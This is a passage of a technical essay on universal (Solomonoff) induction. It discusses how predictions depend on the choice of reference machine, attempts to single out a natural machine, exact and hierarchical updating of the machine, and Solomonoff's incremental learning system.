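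| What was run | Number of programs or machines | Different strings printed | Longest string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machines with four states | 11,019,960,576 | 1,832 | 16 bits |
| Turing machines with five states | 26,559,922,791,424 | 99,608 | 49 bits |
| IMP2 programs of up to 40 bits | 2,199,020,109,825 | 145 | 7 bits |

The correlation between the IMP2 and Turing machine estimates varied widely with the range of strings compared, and was sometimes absent. Leyva-Acosta and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive to the reference machine, even when the machine is optimal and not deliberately biased. They also suggest that some languages may need a much larger set of programs before their results stabilize. Within IMP2, the frequency-based estimates correlated strongly with the length of the shortest program found, which supports using frequency as a stand-in for program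 length on a single machine.

*How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) raises the more basic objection that the coding theorem has a constant of its own, which is mentioned but then ignored in these experiments. The complexities involved are below about 20 bits, and the constant is likely to outweigh values that small.

The figures for IMP2 show how far the experiments are from the conditions of the invariance theorem. An IMP2 program begins with the number of a sentence in a list of all possible sentences, and a number that takes k binary digits to encode adds 2k + 1 bits to the program. Leyva-Acosta and colleagues give the example of a short program that computes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Its number in the list has 90 decimal digits, which adds nearly 600 bits. The while-loop inside it takes 147 bits on its own, so no program of 40 bits can contain that loop, let alone an interpreter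 for another language. Picking out one five-state Turing machine takes about 45 bits, which is also much less than any interpreter in the table above. The invariance theorem relies on interpreters, and the programs in the experiments are almost certainly much too short to contain one. The experiments mainly compare the basic operations of each language. Turing machines and cellular automata both apply simple local rules to a row of cells, which may be why their rankings agreed, while IMP2 does arithmetic.

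### Neth's dilemma

Even with long data and modest constants, there is a problem with using the invariance theorem to defend predictors that run on real computers. Neth argues that defenders of universal induction can't combine their standard answers to two objections. The first objection is that the prior depends on U, and they answer that the predictions from different universal priors converge. The second is that nobody can compute the prior, and they answer that computable approximations exist.

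The convergence answer depends on dominance. Since any two universal priors dominate each other, neither can assign probability zero to something that the other considers possible. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two probability distributions with this property will almost surely come to agree as the data grow. The agreement extends beyond the next bit to every question about the future. (Neth applies the theorem to the rescaled priors, which are true probability distributions.)

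Computable approximations can lack this property. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor p gives probability zero to some computable sequence D, built to contradict p's prediction at each step. Another computable predictor p' likewise gives probability zero to its own sequence D'. But p may give D' a positive probability, and then the theorem does not apply.

Neth's own example starts with a predictor p' that treats every sequence as tosses of a fair coin. Putnam's construction then gives the sequence of all zeros. Let p divide its prior equally between the fair coin and "zeros forever". If the data are all zeros, p gives another zero a probability of 99.95% after ten bits, and this approaches 100%, while p' always gives it 50%. p also approaches certainty that all future bits will be zeros, which p' always gives probability zero. At the start, p gave this disagreement a probability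 of one half. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that whenever p gives positive probability to something that p' rules out, p must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they see the same data.

The same argument applies whether p and p' come from two reference machines or from two ways of approximating the prior on the same machine, so agreeing on a single U would not be enough. The argument shows only that approximations are not guaranteed to agree, not that any particular pair will diverge.

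Sterkenburg shows that it is hard to dismiss p and p' as not being serious approximations to a universal prior. For any computable prediction method, there is a universal machine and a set of finite limits under which the method counts as an approximation. The construction is much like that of V. It reserves a short prefix for the chosen method and makes all the other prefixes so long that the search reaches its limit before it gets to them. Unless we fix the machine in advance, the advice to approximate the universal prior therefore rules out no computable method.

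Another reply is to accept only approximations that rule out the same things, which would restore convergence. Neth answers that they would then all give probability zero to some of the same computable sequences, whereas the point of a universal prior was to rule out none. This loss may be acceptable in practice. Two predictors could each mix all the sources that a program can simulate within some time limit, with different weights. Each would dominate the other, and they would converge on data from any source in the class. A computer with limited time could hardly use the slower sources anyway. But ensuring that both predictors use the same class takes some care, because an interpreter adds running time as well as program length, so a program that meets the time limit on U may exceed it on V.

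A referee of Neth's paper suggested another way out, in which a person adopts an incomputable universal prior as their actual beliefs and treats the approximations as tools for calculating and reporting them. It wouldn't matter if the tools gave different results, just as it doesn't matter that two pocket calculators round differently. Neth grants that this would avoid the dilemma if anyone could hold such a prior. But it seems plausible that a physical agent can only represent and act on a computable prior, in which case the agent has only the approximation.

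Neth aims the dilemma at those who want a prior that assumes nothing beyond computability. Subjective Bayesians, who regard a prior as an expression of personal assumptions, do not need to answer it, because they never expected all reasonable people to converge. Sterkenburg concludes that every usable learning method has a bias, and that its designer would do better to choose that bias carefully than to try to approximate universality.

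## Can one machine be singled out?

The invariance theorem applies equally to all universal machines, including those built to make an absurd prediction. Anyone applying universal induction to short data therefore needs another way to deal with the choice of U. Some researchers look for a natural machine that everyone should use, while others leave U open and claim only what holds for every universal machine. Solomonoff came to welcome the choice because it is a good way to build in what a predictor already knows.

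### The search for a natural machine

In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) calls identifying "natural" universal machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. A solution would determine the constants that appear in most of the field's results. Hutter sets a moderate goal, which is to list several properties that a natural machine should have and show that at least one machine has them all, and a grand goal, which is to find the single best machine.

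Hutter has proposed in other work that natural machines should have short interpreters for each other. Tromp's two languages would pass this test, but a machine with a million random bits built in would fail it, because an ordinary language needs about a million bits to imitate it.

However, the test needs a machine to start from. An interpreter's length depends on the language it is written in, so to certify V as natural we need a machine U that we already accept, and to certify U we need another. Requiring a group of machines with short interpreters for each other doesn't help, because languages that all have an instruction for printing the same million random bits can also form such a group.

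Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to avoid this regress by considering all universal machines at once, reasoning that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. Suppose V is an ordinary machine U with a patternless 20-bit string built in, like the biased weather machine above. V needs one bit to imitate U, but U needs about twenty bits to imitate V.

Müller turns this asymmetry into a random walk. After a universal machine reads one random bit, that bit affects how it treats the rest of its input, so it has in effect become another machine. At least one of the two possible bits must lead to a machine that is still universal. If both do, the walk goes to each with probability one half. If only one does, the walk always goes to that machine. The walk therefore moves to another machine through a k-bit interpreter with probability at least 2^(−k).

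If there were only the two machines U and V, the walk would go from V to U every time, and from U to V about once in 2^20 steps. In the long run it would spend about a millionth of its time at V. For all universal machines together, the long-run shares μ would have to satisfy

μ(U) = Σ μ(V) P_V(U), where V runs over all universal machines and P_V(U) is the probability of moving from V to U.

A set of shares that satisfies this equation and adds up to one is a stationary distribution. It would serve as a hyperprior over reference machines, and the average Σ μ(U) P_U(x) would be a prior that doesn't depend on the choice of machine.

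Müller proved that no such distribution exists. The proof uses an endless chain of universal machines M_1, M_2, M_3 and so on, in which each machine almost always turns into the next. A simple chain of this kind works as follows:

- M_i reads i + 1 bits.
- If they are all zeros, it treats the rest of the input as U would.
- Otherwise, it treats the rest as M_(i+1) would.

Every M_i is universal, because it can turn into U. The walk goes from M_1 to U with probability 1/4, from M_2 with probability 1/8, from M_3 with probability 1/16, and so on. The chance that it never returns to U is 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × …, or about 58%. The walk can reach M_1 from any universal machine, so it eventually stops returning to U and visits each machine only finitely many times. Each machine's long-run share is therefore zero, so the shares can't add up to one. Müller compares the machines in the chain to a computer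 virus, because each mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

### Renaming the outputs

The walk does settle down on some smaller collections of machines, but Müller has a more general argument against finding a natural collection. A rule can swap two outputs, say a million zeros and a patternless string of a million bits, and leave all other outputs alone. If we apply this rule to every machine in the collection, and U with the prefix u imitated V before, it still does, because the outputs of both have changed in the same way. The interpreters keep their lengths and the machines keep their long-run shares, but the patternless string now has a short program and the million zeros do not.

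Nothing about the interpreters shows which of the two collections is natural. The argument also gives a second proof that the walk has no stationary distribution on the set of all universal machines. That set contains every renamed version of every machine. All the renamed versions of a given machine would need equal probabilities, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to one.

Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must leave at least this ambiguity, which he interprets as the freedom to rename the objects that the strings describe. His argument rules out any criterion based only on how machines imitate one another, including the requirement that interpreters be short. A criterion that also fixes what the strings stand for could avoid the problem, but it would have to rely on something outside the theory of computation.

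### Physics or agreement

Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, proposes the universe itself as the reference machine. Volume replaces program length, so the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical machine that can emit it. The probability of a message comes from summing the weights of all the machines that can emit it, where a machine of volume V has a weight proportional to e^(−λV).

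This definition does penalise odd machines, because storing a million useless bits or arbitrarily reshuffling the list of programs takes up space. Özkural makes this point in reply to the philosopher Panu Raatikainen, who used deliberately unnatural numberings of the computable functions to argue that no way of representing them is privileged.

But the definition itself requires several choices. One is the constant λ, which sets how heavily volume counts. Özkural considers λ = 1 unbiased and favours Planck units, the natural units of fundamental physics, but says a smaller λ may be better. A cubic nanometre contains about 2.4 × 10^77 Planck volumes. With λ = 1, a machine one cubic nanometre larger than another would have e^(−2.4 × 10^77) times the other's weight, so in practice only the smallest machine would matter. Özkural also offers six alternatives to volume, based on energy and on action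 (energy multiplied by time), and these may not rank messages in the same order.

Someone must also decide which physical events count as which symbols. In Özkural's illustration, the machine emits photons and a sensor reads each frequency as a symbol. A different sensor could read the same photons as a different message, so Müller's renaming applies here too. A complicated renaming would need a complicated sensor, but the definition includes only the volume of the machine that emits the message.

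The physical prior also gives probability zero to any message that no machine in the observable universe could emit, so it doesn't dominate the other priors, and the guarantees that depend on dominance don't automatically carry over. Özkural thinks physics rules out such messages, and so considers the zero probability realistic. Özkural also accepts that the universe is a very low-level computer, which is a more practical difficulty. Describing a stock market in terms of elementary particles would be hopeless, so Özkural adds a memory bank of prior knowledge for the programs to draw on, and its contents differ from user to user.

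Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, suggest that people could agree on a machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. They could pick a machine that is easy to build, or one that keeps the constants in the theorems small. Each person's own knowledge goes on a second input tape, the oracle, which programs can consult. If the oracle holds a copy of the World Wide Web, a program that prints *Hamlet* needs to contain little more than the play's address in that copy.

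The oracle can also contain interpreters. If it starts with interpreters for three languages, a program can select one with a code of one or three bits, plus a fixed overhead, instead of including the interpreter itself.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a rival predictor can beat this scheme only if its code contains information about the data that the oracle lacks, and that its advantage in total log loss is at most the amount of that information, plus a constant. A predictor with next year's share prices written into it would do better, but no short program can reliably produce such a predictor from what the oracle contains. They therefore prefer the term "accessibility" to "simplicity". For example, *Hamlet* is long and intricate, but it is very accessible to anyone with an internet connection.

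This kind of agreement is easier to reach than a proof that one machine is best, but it settles less, because two people who share a machine but have different oracles can still make different forecasts.

### Only what holds for every machine

Researchers in algorithmic information theory usually avoid the problem by proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) shows the consequences of building a theory about the world on this rule. The paper is an adversarial collaboration between McQueen, who believes in an external physical world, and Müller, who defends algorithmic idealism. In algorithmic idealism, the basic facts concern individual observers, and the external world is derived from them.

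In the simplest version of Müller's theory, an observer at a given moment is a string of bits x. The chance of each next bit is the rescaled prediction of the universal prior P_U. U can be any universal machine, as long as it stays the same as the string grows. Only statements that hold for every choice of U count as predictions of the theory.

The encoding of an observer as bits must not matter either. The theory allows any computable re-encoding that keeps or flips each bit depending on the bits before it. One of these flips only the ninth bit, and applying it to the output of a universal machine gives another universal machine. In the opening example, language A gave odds of 256 to one that a 0 would follow 01101010. With the ninth bit flipped, the same language gives those odds for a 1, so no forecast of that bit can hold for every machine.

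Statements about the long run can hold for every machine. As a run of 1s gets longer, the probability of another 1 approaches 100% on every machine, though how many 1s it takes to get close depends on the machine. Müller also derives that an observer's experiences may come to look as if a simple, computable external world had produced them, and that simpler worlds are more likely.

The theory is meant to answer questions that ordinary physics leaves open, such as what someone should expect to experience if a computer is about to simulate many slightly different copies of them. McQueen and Müller admit that it doesn't quite give concrete probabilities here. Under the theory, the person should pick a universal prior, and therefore a machine, ideally long before the event, and update the prior as usual. In another example, surgeons separate the two halves of a patient's brain and put them in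 different bodies. McQueen takes the theory to give each outcome a probability of about one half, since the two futures are about equally compressible. By the theory's own rule, this number can't be a prediction, because some other universal machine gives 90% and 10%.

Comparisons between very unequal probabilities are less sensitive to the choice of machine. In some cosmological models, brains that form by chance, with false memories, vastly outnumber ordinary ones. If we judged by their numbers alone, we should each expect to be such a brain and to disintegrate shortly. Müller replies that an ordinary future is a far more compressible continuation of a person's memories than a chaotic one, and is therefore far more likely, however many of these brains exist.

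Whether this still holds on another machine depends on the size of the gap. McQueen and Müller consider roughly the next hundred bits of experience, for which a convenient machine might give odds of around 2^100 to one at best. Tromp's interpreters total 747 bits, so the invariance theorem alone would allow a switch between those two languages to reverse the odds. This is a worst case, and the limit on the total log loss means that such large reversals must be rare over a lifetime of data. McQueen and Müller compare the situation to calculations in quantum field theory that work when some quantity is "small", which physicists carry out without defining "small" exactly.

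The rule of accepting only what holds for every machine is therefore reasonable for a theory about observers with huge memories. It is much less useful to someone who has twenty days of weather records and wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow, because it gives them no forecast.

### The machine as prior knowledge

Solomonoff also once looked for an objective machine. According to Özkural, he found one but rejected it because it contained no prior information. He had come to see subjectivity as a desirable and necessary feature of algorithmic probability.

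The case for this view is mostly practical. Someone who has worked with prime numbers will find the pattern in 01101010 sooner than someone who has not. Solomonoff would not call either of them irrational, because they have different experience and each one's reference machine records it. A machine with no prior knowledge would have to rediscover everything, which would take much more search time. Solomonoff also wanted the machine to change as the system learns.

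The oracle of Ebtekar and colleagues serves the same purpose. They point out that one can build any finite oracle into the description of another universal machine, which makes the scheme ordinary universal induction on that machine.

However, putting an idea into the machine only shortens the programs that use it, whereas giving the predictor more data can confirm the idea. Ebtekar and colleagues compare a predictor that has observed n zeros with a fresh predictor that has the n zeros only on its oracle. As n grows, the first predictor's probability for a 1 falls to zero. The fresh predictor's probability stays above some fixed positive level, because it must give some probability to a new task unrelated to the old record.

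If U expresses personal knowledge, it is hard to argue that universal induction justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Sterkenburg points out that every probability distribution corresponds to some code in which likelier strings have shorter descriptions. A predictor that assigns high probability to all emeralds turning blue next year is also biased towards simplicity, in a language where that change has a short description. A bias towards simplicity therefore doesn't rule out any predictor until someone specifies the language.

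The connection between short programs and high probability also depends on the fair coin that fills the input tape. Suppose the coin lands on 1 nine times in ten. A ten-bit program of all 1s then has probability 0.35, and a ten-bit program of all 0s has probability 10^(−10), so length alone no longer determines a program's probability. Yet Sterkenburg proved that the universal machines produce exactly the same class of priors with this coin as with a fair one. We can therefore describe any universal prior as a preference for short programs, but we don't have to. Dominance guarantees convergence however we describe the prior.

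Solomonoff's convergence bound is smaller for sources with short programs, which a defender of the razor could cite in its favor. But any mixture of predictors has a bound of the same form, with a smaller limit on the errors for sources that have more prior weight. The bound therefore shows that a predictor quickly learns sources to which it already gave high prior weight. Someone could still argue for one particular machine, but Sterkenburg says that such arguments "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases".

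Michael Timothy Bennett makes a related argument in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024). Simplicity is a property of a description's form, but its success in new cases depends on what it does when interpreted. The prime rule is much longer in language B than in language A, but it makes the same predictions in both. Any link between short descriptions and good predictions must therefore come from the interpreter. If short programs in our languages do tend to predict well, the reason lies in the languages, and perhaps in how people came to design them.

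Solomonoff could accept all of this, since he wanted a language shaped by experience. But experience can't supply the whole language. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of an unknown function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same set. Suppose we have seen it take 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and the same number of them take 0 to each of the 19 possible values. Without some initial preference among the functions, we have no reason to guess from the data that 0 goes to 0.

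The same is true of whole functions. However many we have already learned, they fit equally well with every possible next one. Anyone who updates a reference machine from experience must therefore start with a machine that was not derived from experience. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that in the evolution of life, chemistry supplied the initial bias, because molecules form some simple computing mechanisms far more often than others.

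## Replacing the machine after each task: the exact update

Solomonoff wanted a predictor to start with some universal machine and rebuild it as it learns. Suppose it has 100 prediction problems to solve in sequence. Solomonoff thought it would be best to find one short program that covers the whole batch, but that search can take very long. His shortcut is to solve the first problem on the original machine M and then replace M with a machine M'. For the second problem, M' should make the same predictions that M would make from both problems together. After the second problem, M'' replaces M', and so on up to the hundredth. He compares the process to a human infant, who is born with some expectations, such as that there will be air to breathe, and adds to them through experience.

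To keep to one notation, we can write U for M and U' for M'. Let x be the data from the first problem and y any possible beginning of the second. The proposal then asks for a machine U' with

P_U'(y) = P_U(xy)/P_U(x).

The right-hand side is the probability that U, fed random bits, goes on to print y if it has already printed x.

### A machine that hides the first task

A machine that makes the right predictions is easy to describe. Let U_x run U on its input and print only what U prints after x. If U's output doesn't start with x, U_x prints nothing. On random bits, U_x prints y whenever U prints xy, so its prior gives y the probability P_U(xy).

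U_x is universal. For any machine M, there is another machine that prints x and then behaves like M. U has a prefix that makes it simulate this other machine, and the same prefix makes U_x behave like M, because U_x omits the initial x from its output.

After x and y, both U and U_x give the next bit b the probability P_U(xyb)/P_U(xy). The only exception is the first bit of the new problem, where the probabilities U_x gives to 0 and 1 are in the right proportion but far too small. Solomonoff's rescaling corrects this.

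However, U_x doesn't shorten any programs, because a program for y on U_x is a program for xy on U and has to solve the first problem again. If P_U(x) is 2^(−1,000), U_x prints something on random input at most once in 2^1,000 attempts, and a Levin search on U_x takes as long as a search for both solutions at once. Dividing by P_U(x) would remove this burden by making the programs about 1,000 bits shorter.

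### The cost of dividing

To shorten the programs by the right amount, we need to know P_U(x) at least roughly. Let k be −log2 P_U(x), rounded down. Some universal machine has the prior 2^k P_U(xy), which is within a factor of two of the ratio Solomonoff asked for. A program can approximate this prior from below, and the prior's total is at most one, so by a result of Wood and colleagues some machine has it. We can make that machine universal by reserving a small share of its input for imitating U_x.

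But k is roughly the Kolmogorov complexity of x, which no general procedure can compute. If we choose k too large, the probabilities may add up to more than one, and no machine can have such probabilities.

The exact ratio is even harder to compute. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that no procedure can approximate such ratios from below. If a general method could take any x and return a machine U' with exactly this prior, we could approximate the ratio from below by running the programs of U', so no such method exists.

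Sterkenburg's short proof supposes that some procedure can approximate the predictions from below, and uses it to build a sequence. The sequence starts with 1s. The predictor learns this pattern, so the procedure's lower bound on the probability of another 1 eventually rises above one half. The next bit is then a 0, followed by more 1s until the same thing happens again, and so on forever. A program can generate this sequence, so a universal predictor must learn it. Yet the predictor gives the wrong bit a probability above one half infinitely often.

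Suppose a search has found programs for x with a total weight of 2^(−10), and half of this weight belongs to programs that continue with y. The estimated ratio is 1/2. If the search then finds a 9-bit program that prints x but not y, the estimate falls to 1/6. Another 9-bit program, which prints xy, brings it back to 1/2. Leike and Hutter call such a quantity limit computable, because the estimates converge to the right value but nobody can tell when they are close. They show that the rescaled prior is also limit computable.

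Solomonoff says that one can find M' exactly, though the construction is "very time consuming". The published paper gives only the placeholder "(reference)" instead of a citation for this. The claim is true if M' only has to make the same predictions, since U_x does that, but false if we want a general method that also gives M' the short programs that made the update attractive.

One way to avoid the division is to give x to the machine on a second input tape, as in the oracle scheme of Ebtekar and colleagues. Building this machine takes no more work than copying x. *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (Vitányi, 2012) studies both the second tape and the ratio, for programs that print a string and stop. With a second tape, the prior can be approximated from below by a program and dominates all others of its kind. It also gives y a probability of 2^−ℓ, up to a constant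 factor, where ℓ is the length of the shortest program for y given x. The ratio doesn't match 2^−ℓ in this way because it involves the complexity of x, the same number that was missing above, which a program can't compute even when it can read x. However, data on a second tape don't count as evidence, as the example of the oracle full of zeros showed.

### Updating the machine is conditioning

Suppose we had the exact U' anyway. It would still be able to learn anything that U can learn. The earlier bound on errors after a background record rests on an inequality that Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, prove. For every semimeasure ν that a program can approximate from below,

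P_U(xy)/P_U(x) ≥ c · 2^(−K(ν|x) − K(n)) · ν(y),

where n is the length of x and c depends only on U. Describing ν on the updated machine therefore takes about as many bits as describing it to someone who has already seen x, plus a few for n.

This is the learning that Solomonoff wanted, but U already does it without any replacement. When data x arrive, the weight w_i of each predictor ν_i in the universal mixture becomes

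w_i ν_i(x)/P_U(x).

The exact update is Bayes' rule, also called conditioning. Suppose a predictor has a 20-bit description on U and gave x probability 2^(−10), while the whole mixture gave it 2^(−25). The predictor's new weight is 2^(−20) × 2^(−10)/2^(−25) = 2^(−5), as if its description had shrunk to five bits. Solomonoff (2009) observes in *Algorithmic Probability* that changes to a computer language can express any conceivable prior. We can therefore describe the same step either as learning from x or as moving to a machine with shorter descriptions of whatever predicted x well.

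The intermediate machines also leave no trace in later predictions. If U'' replaces U' after the second problem, then for any beginning z of the third

P_U''(z) = P_U'(yz)/P_U'(y) = P_U(xyz)/P_U(xy),

because P_U(x) cancels. After 99 exact updates, the predictions for the hundredth problem are the ones U would have made from the whole record. The total log loss is the same too, so the exact update can't make the predictor more accurate. A scheme that changes the machine can only gain something by saving computation or by treating the boundaries between tasks differently.

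Updating the machine after each task can save a lot of computation. Suppose the shortest solution to the first problem takes 30 bits, and the second problem takes 25 more once that solution is available. If each test takes a microsecond, a Levin search for the combined 55-bit program takes on the order of 2^55 microseconds, or more than a thousand years. Solving the problems one at a time takes about 18 minutes for the first and half a minute for the second.

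But the quick method keeps only the first solution it finds. There might also be a 33-bit solution to the first problem that can be reused to solve the second with only five more bits. The exact update keeps both solutions in proportion to their weights, and after the second problem the 38-bit combination outweighs the 55-bit one by 131,072 to one. A search that kept only the 30-bit solution can't reuse the 33-bit one to find the shorter combination. Any practical approximation to U' has to balance speed against this kind of loss.

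### When the tasks are separate

So far the record has been one long string, with each problem following directly after the last. That can mislead a predictor when the tasks are separate examples of the same thing. Young points out that joining sequences can add information that none of them contains, for instance if someone has sorted them. A good predictor that sees the surnames Adams, Baker and Clark in that order would expect the next to start with D or a later letter, which is a mistake if the next surname comes from an unsorted source.

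Solomonoff had already dealt with unordered data in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*. For a set of strings D_1, …, D_n, he multiplies the probabilities that each predictor gives to the separate strings, and then adds up the results:

P_U(D_1, …, D_n) = Σ a_j ν_j(D_1) ν_j(D_2) ⋯ ν_j(D_n),

where a_j is 2 to the power of minus the length of the shortest description of ν_j on U. The order makes no difference to a product. The probability of a new string is the value for the enlarged set divided by the value for the old one, so each predictor's influence depends on how well it did on all the earlier strings. If the source has a k-bit description, the expected squared errors, summed over every symbol of every string, come to less than k ln 2.

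Solomonoff considers what happens if someone asks such a system many algebra questions and then suddenly switches to linguistics. Its errors, which had become very small, will jump. This is consistent with the bound because a source that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description than one that can answer only algebra questions, so k is larger. An update that has learned a great deal from earlier tasks does not guarantee small errors on the next task if the subject changes.

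### A hyperprior over machines

Young's hierarchical Solomonoff induction has the same structure, but with whole reference machines in place of the individual predictors. (Young cites only Solomonoff's 1964 paper, not this later construction.) It starts with a hyperprior H, which gives each machine U_i a weight H(U_i). The probability of a single sequence x is

P_H(x) = Σ H(U_i) P_{U_i}(x).

After a data set of separate sequences x_1, …, x_n, the weight of U_i becomes

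H(U_i) P_{U_i}(x_1) P_{U_i}(x_2) ⋯ P_{U_i}(x_n).

The prior for the next sequence is the average of the machines' priors, weighted by these new weights. Within a sequence, each machine's predictions are conditioned on the bits so far, as in ordinary universal induction. When a new sequence begins, every machine starts again from its original prior, and only the weights keep information from earlier sequences.

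For example, two machines A and B might each start with weight 1/2. If A gives every sequence in the data probability 2^(−10) and B gives each of them 2^(−14), each sequence multiplies the odds in favour of A by 16. After three sequences, the weights are 2^(−31) for A and 2^(−43) for B, so the odds are 4,096 to one.

| Sequence | Odds for A beforehand | Log loss of the mixture | Excess over A alone |
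|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 10.913 bits | 0.913 bits |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 10.082 bits | 0.082 bits |
| 3 | 256 to 1 | 10.005 bits | 0.005 bits |
| 4 | 4,096 to 1 | 10.0003 bits | 0.0003 bits |

The weights in this example add up to far less than one. Young doesn't divide them by their total, because a program could then no longer approximate them from below. Solomonoff's ratio has the same problem. Young's solution is the same as using U_x, and it gives the correct relative weights and the correct predictions of each next symbol.

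### The same class of predictors

Young proves that a mixture of universal priors is no more powerful than a single one. If H gives positive weight to every universal machine, and a program can approximate the weights from below, then the mixture P_H is the prior of some universal machine. Conversely, every universal machine's prior has the form P_H for some such H.

The first half follows from the earlier construction that turns a mixture into a machine, where the weights H(U_i) determine the prefix lengths.

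For the converse, take any universal machine U and any hierarchical prior Q. A program can approximate Q from below, so Q is one of the predictors in the mixture P_U and has some positive weight there. Choose a number δ smaller than that weight, take δQ out of the mixture, and rescale what is left:

R = (P_U − δQ)/(1 − δ).

R still gives positive weight to every predictor, so it is also the prior of a universal machine. Since P_U = (1 − δ)R + δQ, P_U is a mixture of universal priors, with most of the weight on R if δ is small. The proof shows that a suitable hyperprior exists, but it doesn't always give a way to find one.

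The theorem only covers predictions for one sequence. Two hyperpriors that agree on the first sequence can still learn very differently from a data set. Let C be a machine that reads one random bit to choose whether to run A or B. Its prior is (P_A + P_B)/2, the same as for the hyperprior in the table. But a hyperprior with all its weight on C learns nothing from one sequence to the next, because C makes a new random choice each time. It loses 10.913 bits on every sequence, while the loss in the table falls towards 10. The hyperprior therefore also determines what is carried over from one task to the next, which P_H alone doesn't determine.

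Young also shows that after any data set, the reweighted mixture is again the prior of some universal machine. So learning from the data set is equivalent to replacing one reference machine with another, as Solomonoff proposed, except that the order of the tasks no longer matters.

### The bound on excess loss

Suppose a source μ generates the sequences independently of one another, and U_μ is a machine whose prior is μ. The sum for P_H includes a term for U_μ, so for any data set X,

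P_H(X) ≥ H(U_μ) P_{U_μ}(X).

Taking logarithms shows that the total log loss of P_H exceeds that of the true source by at most −log2 H(U_μ) bits. Sterkenburg gives the same bound for mixtures in general. In the example, A has weight 1/2, so the excess over A is at most one bit. The first three rows of the table add up to 0.9996.

The bound doesn't grow with the data, so the average excess per sequence goes to zero. If H(U_μ) is 2^(−1,000), the total excess is at most 1,000 bits. The average is then at most 10 bits per sequence over 100 sequences, and at most 0.01 bits over 100,000.

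However, the bound requires H to cover U_μ, which may not be universal. Young suggests in a footnote that if H covers only universal machines, we can pick one of them, U, with a prefix p that makes it behave like U_μ, and use 2^(−|p|) H(U) in place of H(U_μ). This works for one sequence but not for a data set, because U restarts with every sequence and the random input has to supply p again.

The problem appears when every sequence in the data set is ten zeros. A machine that prints only zeros has no loss on this data. Every universal machine gives ten zeros a probability below one, because some of its programs print something else, so it has some loss on each sequence. The excess loss of any mixture of universal machines therefore grows without limit. The average excess loss per sequence still goes to zero, since some universal machines give ten zeros a probability as close to one as we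 like, and H gives all of them some weight. If H covers all machines, which Young also allows, the constant bound holds.

### What stays arbitrary and what stays incomputable

Young acknowledges that the method depends on the hyperprior in the same way that universal induction depends on the reference machine. By the equivalence theorem, every universal prior can be written as a P_H, including the weather machine's prior, which assigns a probability close to 1 to a hundred days of rain. Müller tried to derive a hyperprior from the machines themselves using a random walk, but the attempt failed.

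Data can correct a bad hyperprior, but this takes time. If A starts with a weight of 2^(−1,000) and B has nearly all the rest, A needs 250 sequences to match B's weight, because it gains four bits on B with each sequence. For someone with only a few tasks, the hyperprior determines the forecast, just as the choice of U did for someone with twenty days of weather data.

This form of predictor also assumes that the order of the tasks does not matter. Young's argument for it relies on a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, which says that if the order of an infinite series of observations does not affect its probability, the series behaves like independent draws from an unknown source. Young assumes, without proof, that a version of the theorem holds for the semimeasures used here. In some series the order contains information, as in a course that moves from arithmetic to algebra, and a predictor that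 ignores the order loses that information.

The hierarchical method is no easier to compute than the original. It needs P_{U_i}(x) for infinitely many machines, and each of these values is incomputable. A program also cannot list all the universal machines and only those, since no general test determines whether a machine is universal. Young nevertheless hopes the method can serve as an ideal for trained systems such as language models.

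Young's main worry is that the method is "monolithic", meaning that it treats every machine and every program as a separate unit and evaluates it only by its output. It keeps a thousand weights for a thousand machines that make the same predictions, and it doesn't detect when two programs share a useful subroutine. With unlimited computing power this makes no difference, because the method already includes every combination of subroutines. But a predictor with limited time has to find the useful parts of its earlier solutions and make them easy to reuse.

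## Practical updating: learning which programs to try first

Solomonoff spent about three decades designing a predictor that reuses its earlier solutions. In *LevinSearch79* (1979), he planned a "Thinking Machine" that would work through an ordered sequence of induction problems. *A system for machine learning based on algorithmic probability* (1989) dealt with how to design the sequence. *Progress in Incremental Machine Learning* (2003) and *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* (2010) developed the plan further. The system only changes which programs the next search tries first and does not attempt the exact update.

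### The learning loop

Each problem consists of some inputs and their correct outputs, and the system searches for a function that produces the outputs from the inputs. The candidates come from a grammar for a language such as Lisp or Forth, which lists what each part of a program can be. For example, an expression might be a number, a variable, or an operation applied to two more expressions. The system generates a program by making a series of these choices, and the program's probability is the product of the choices' probabilities. At first, each of k alternatives has probability 1/k. Training changes these probabilities, which make up the guiding distribution.

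In its simplest form, the system repeats four steps:

1. Run Levin search, which gives each program running time in proportion to its probability, until a program produces the right outputs.
2. Add this program to a list of solutions.
3. Compress the list with software that predicts each symbol from the symbols before it.
4. Use the compressor's predictions of how the list would continue as the guiding distribution for the next problem.

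A compressor of this kind encodes a symbol with predicted probability p in about −log2 p bits. If it can add a program to the list in few bits, the search will try that program early. *Teraflop-scale Incremental Machine Learning* (Özkural, 2011) therefore describes each update as an implicit change of reference machine. A program with probability p is in effect −log2 p bits long on the new machine, whatever its length in the original language. Each bit that the update removes from a solution's length halves the time needed to find it.

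This loop keeps only one solution per problem, so it can lose a slightly longer one that would have been more useful later, like the 33-bit solution in the previous section. Solomonoff also describes a fuller version that keeps several. With two solutions for each of ten problems, there are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to pick one solution per problem. The system compresses all 1,024 lists, keeps perhaps the 30 that compress best, and averages their predictions, weighting each list by 2^(-L), where L is its compressed length. A solution that looks second-best on its own problem can still affect the predictions if it shares parts with solutions to the other problems.

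### Counts and context

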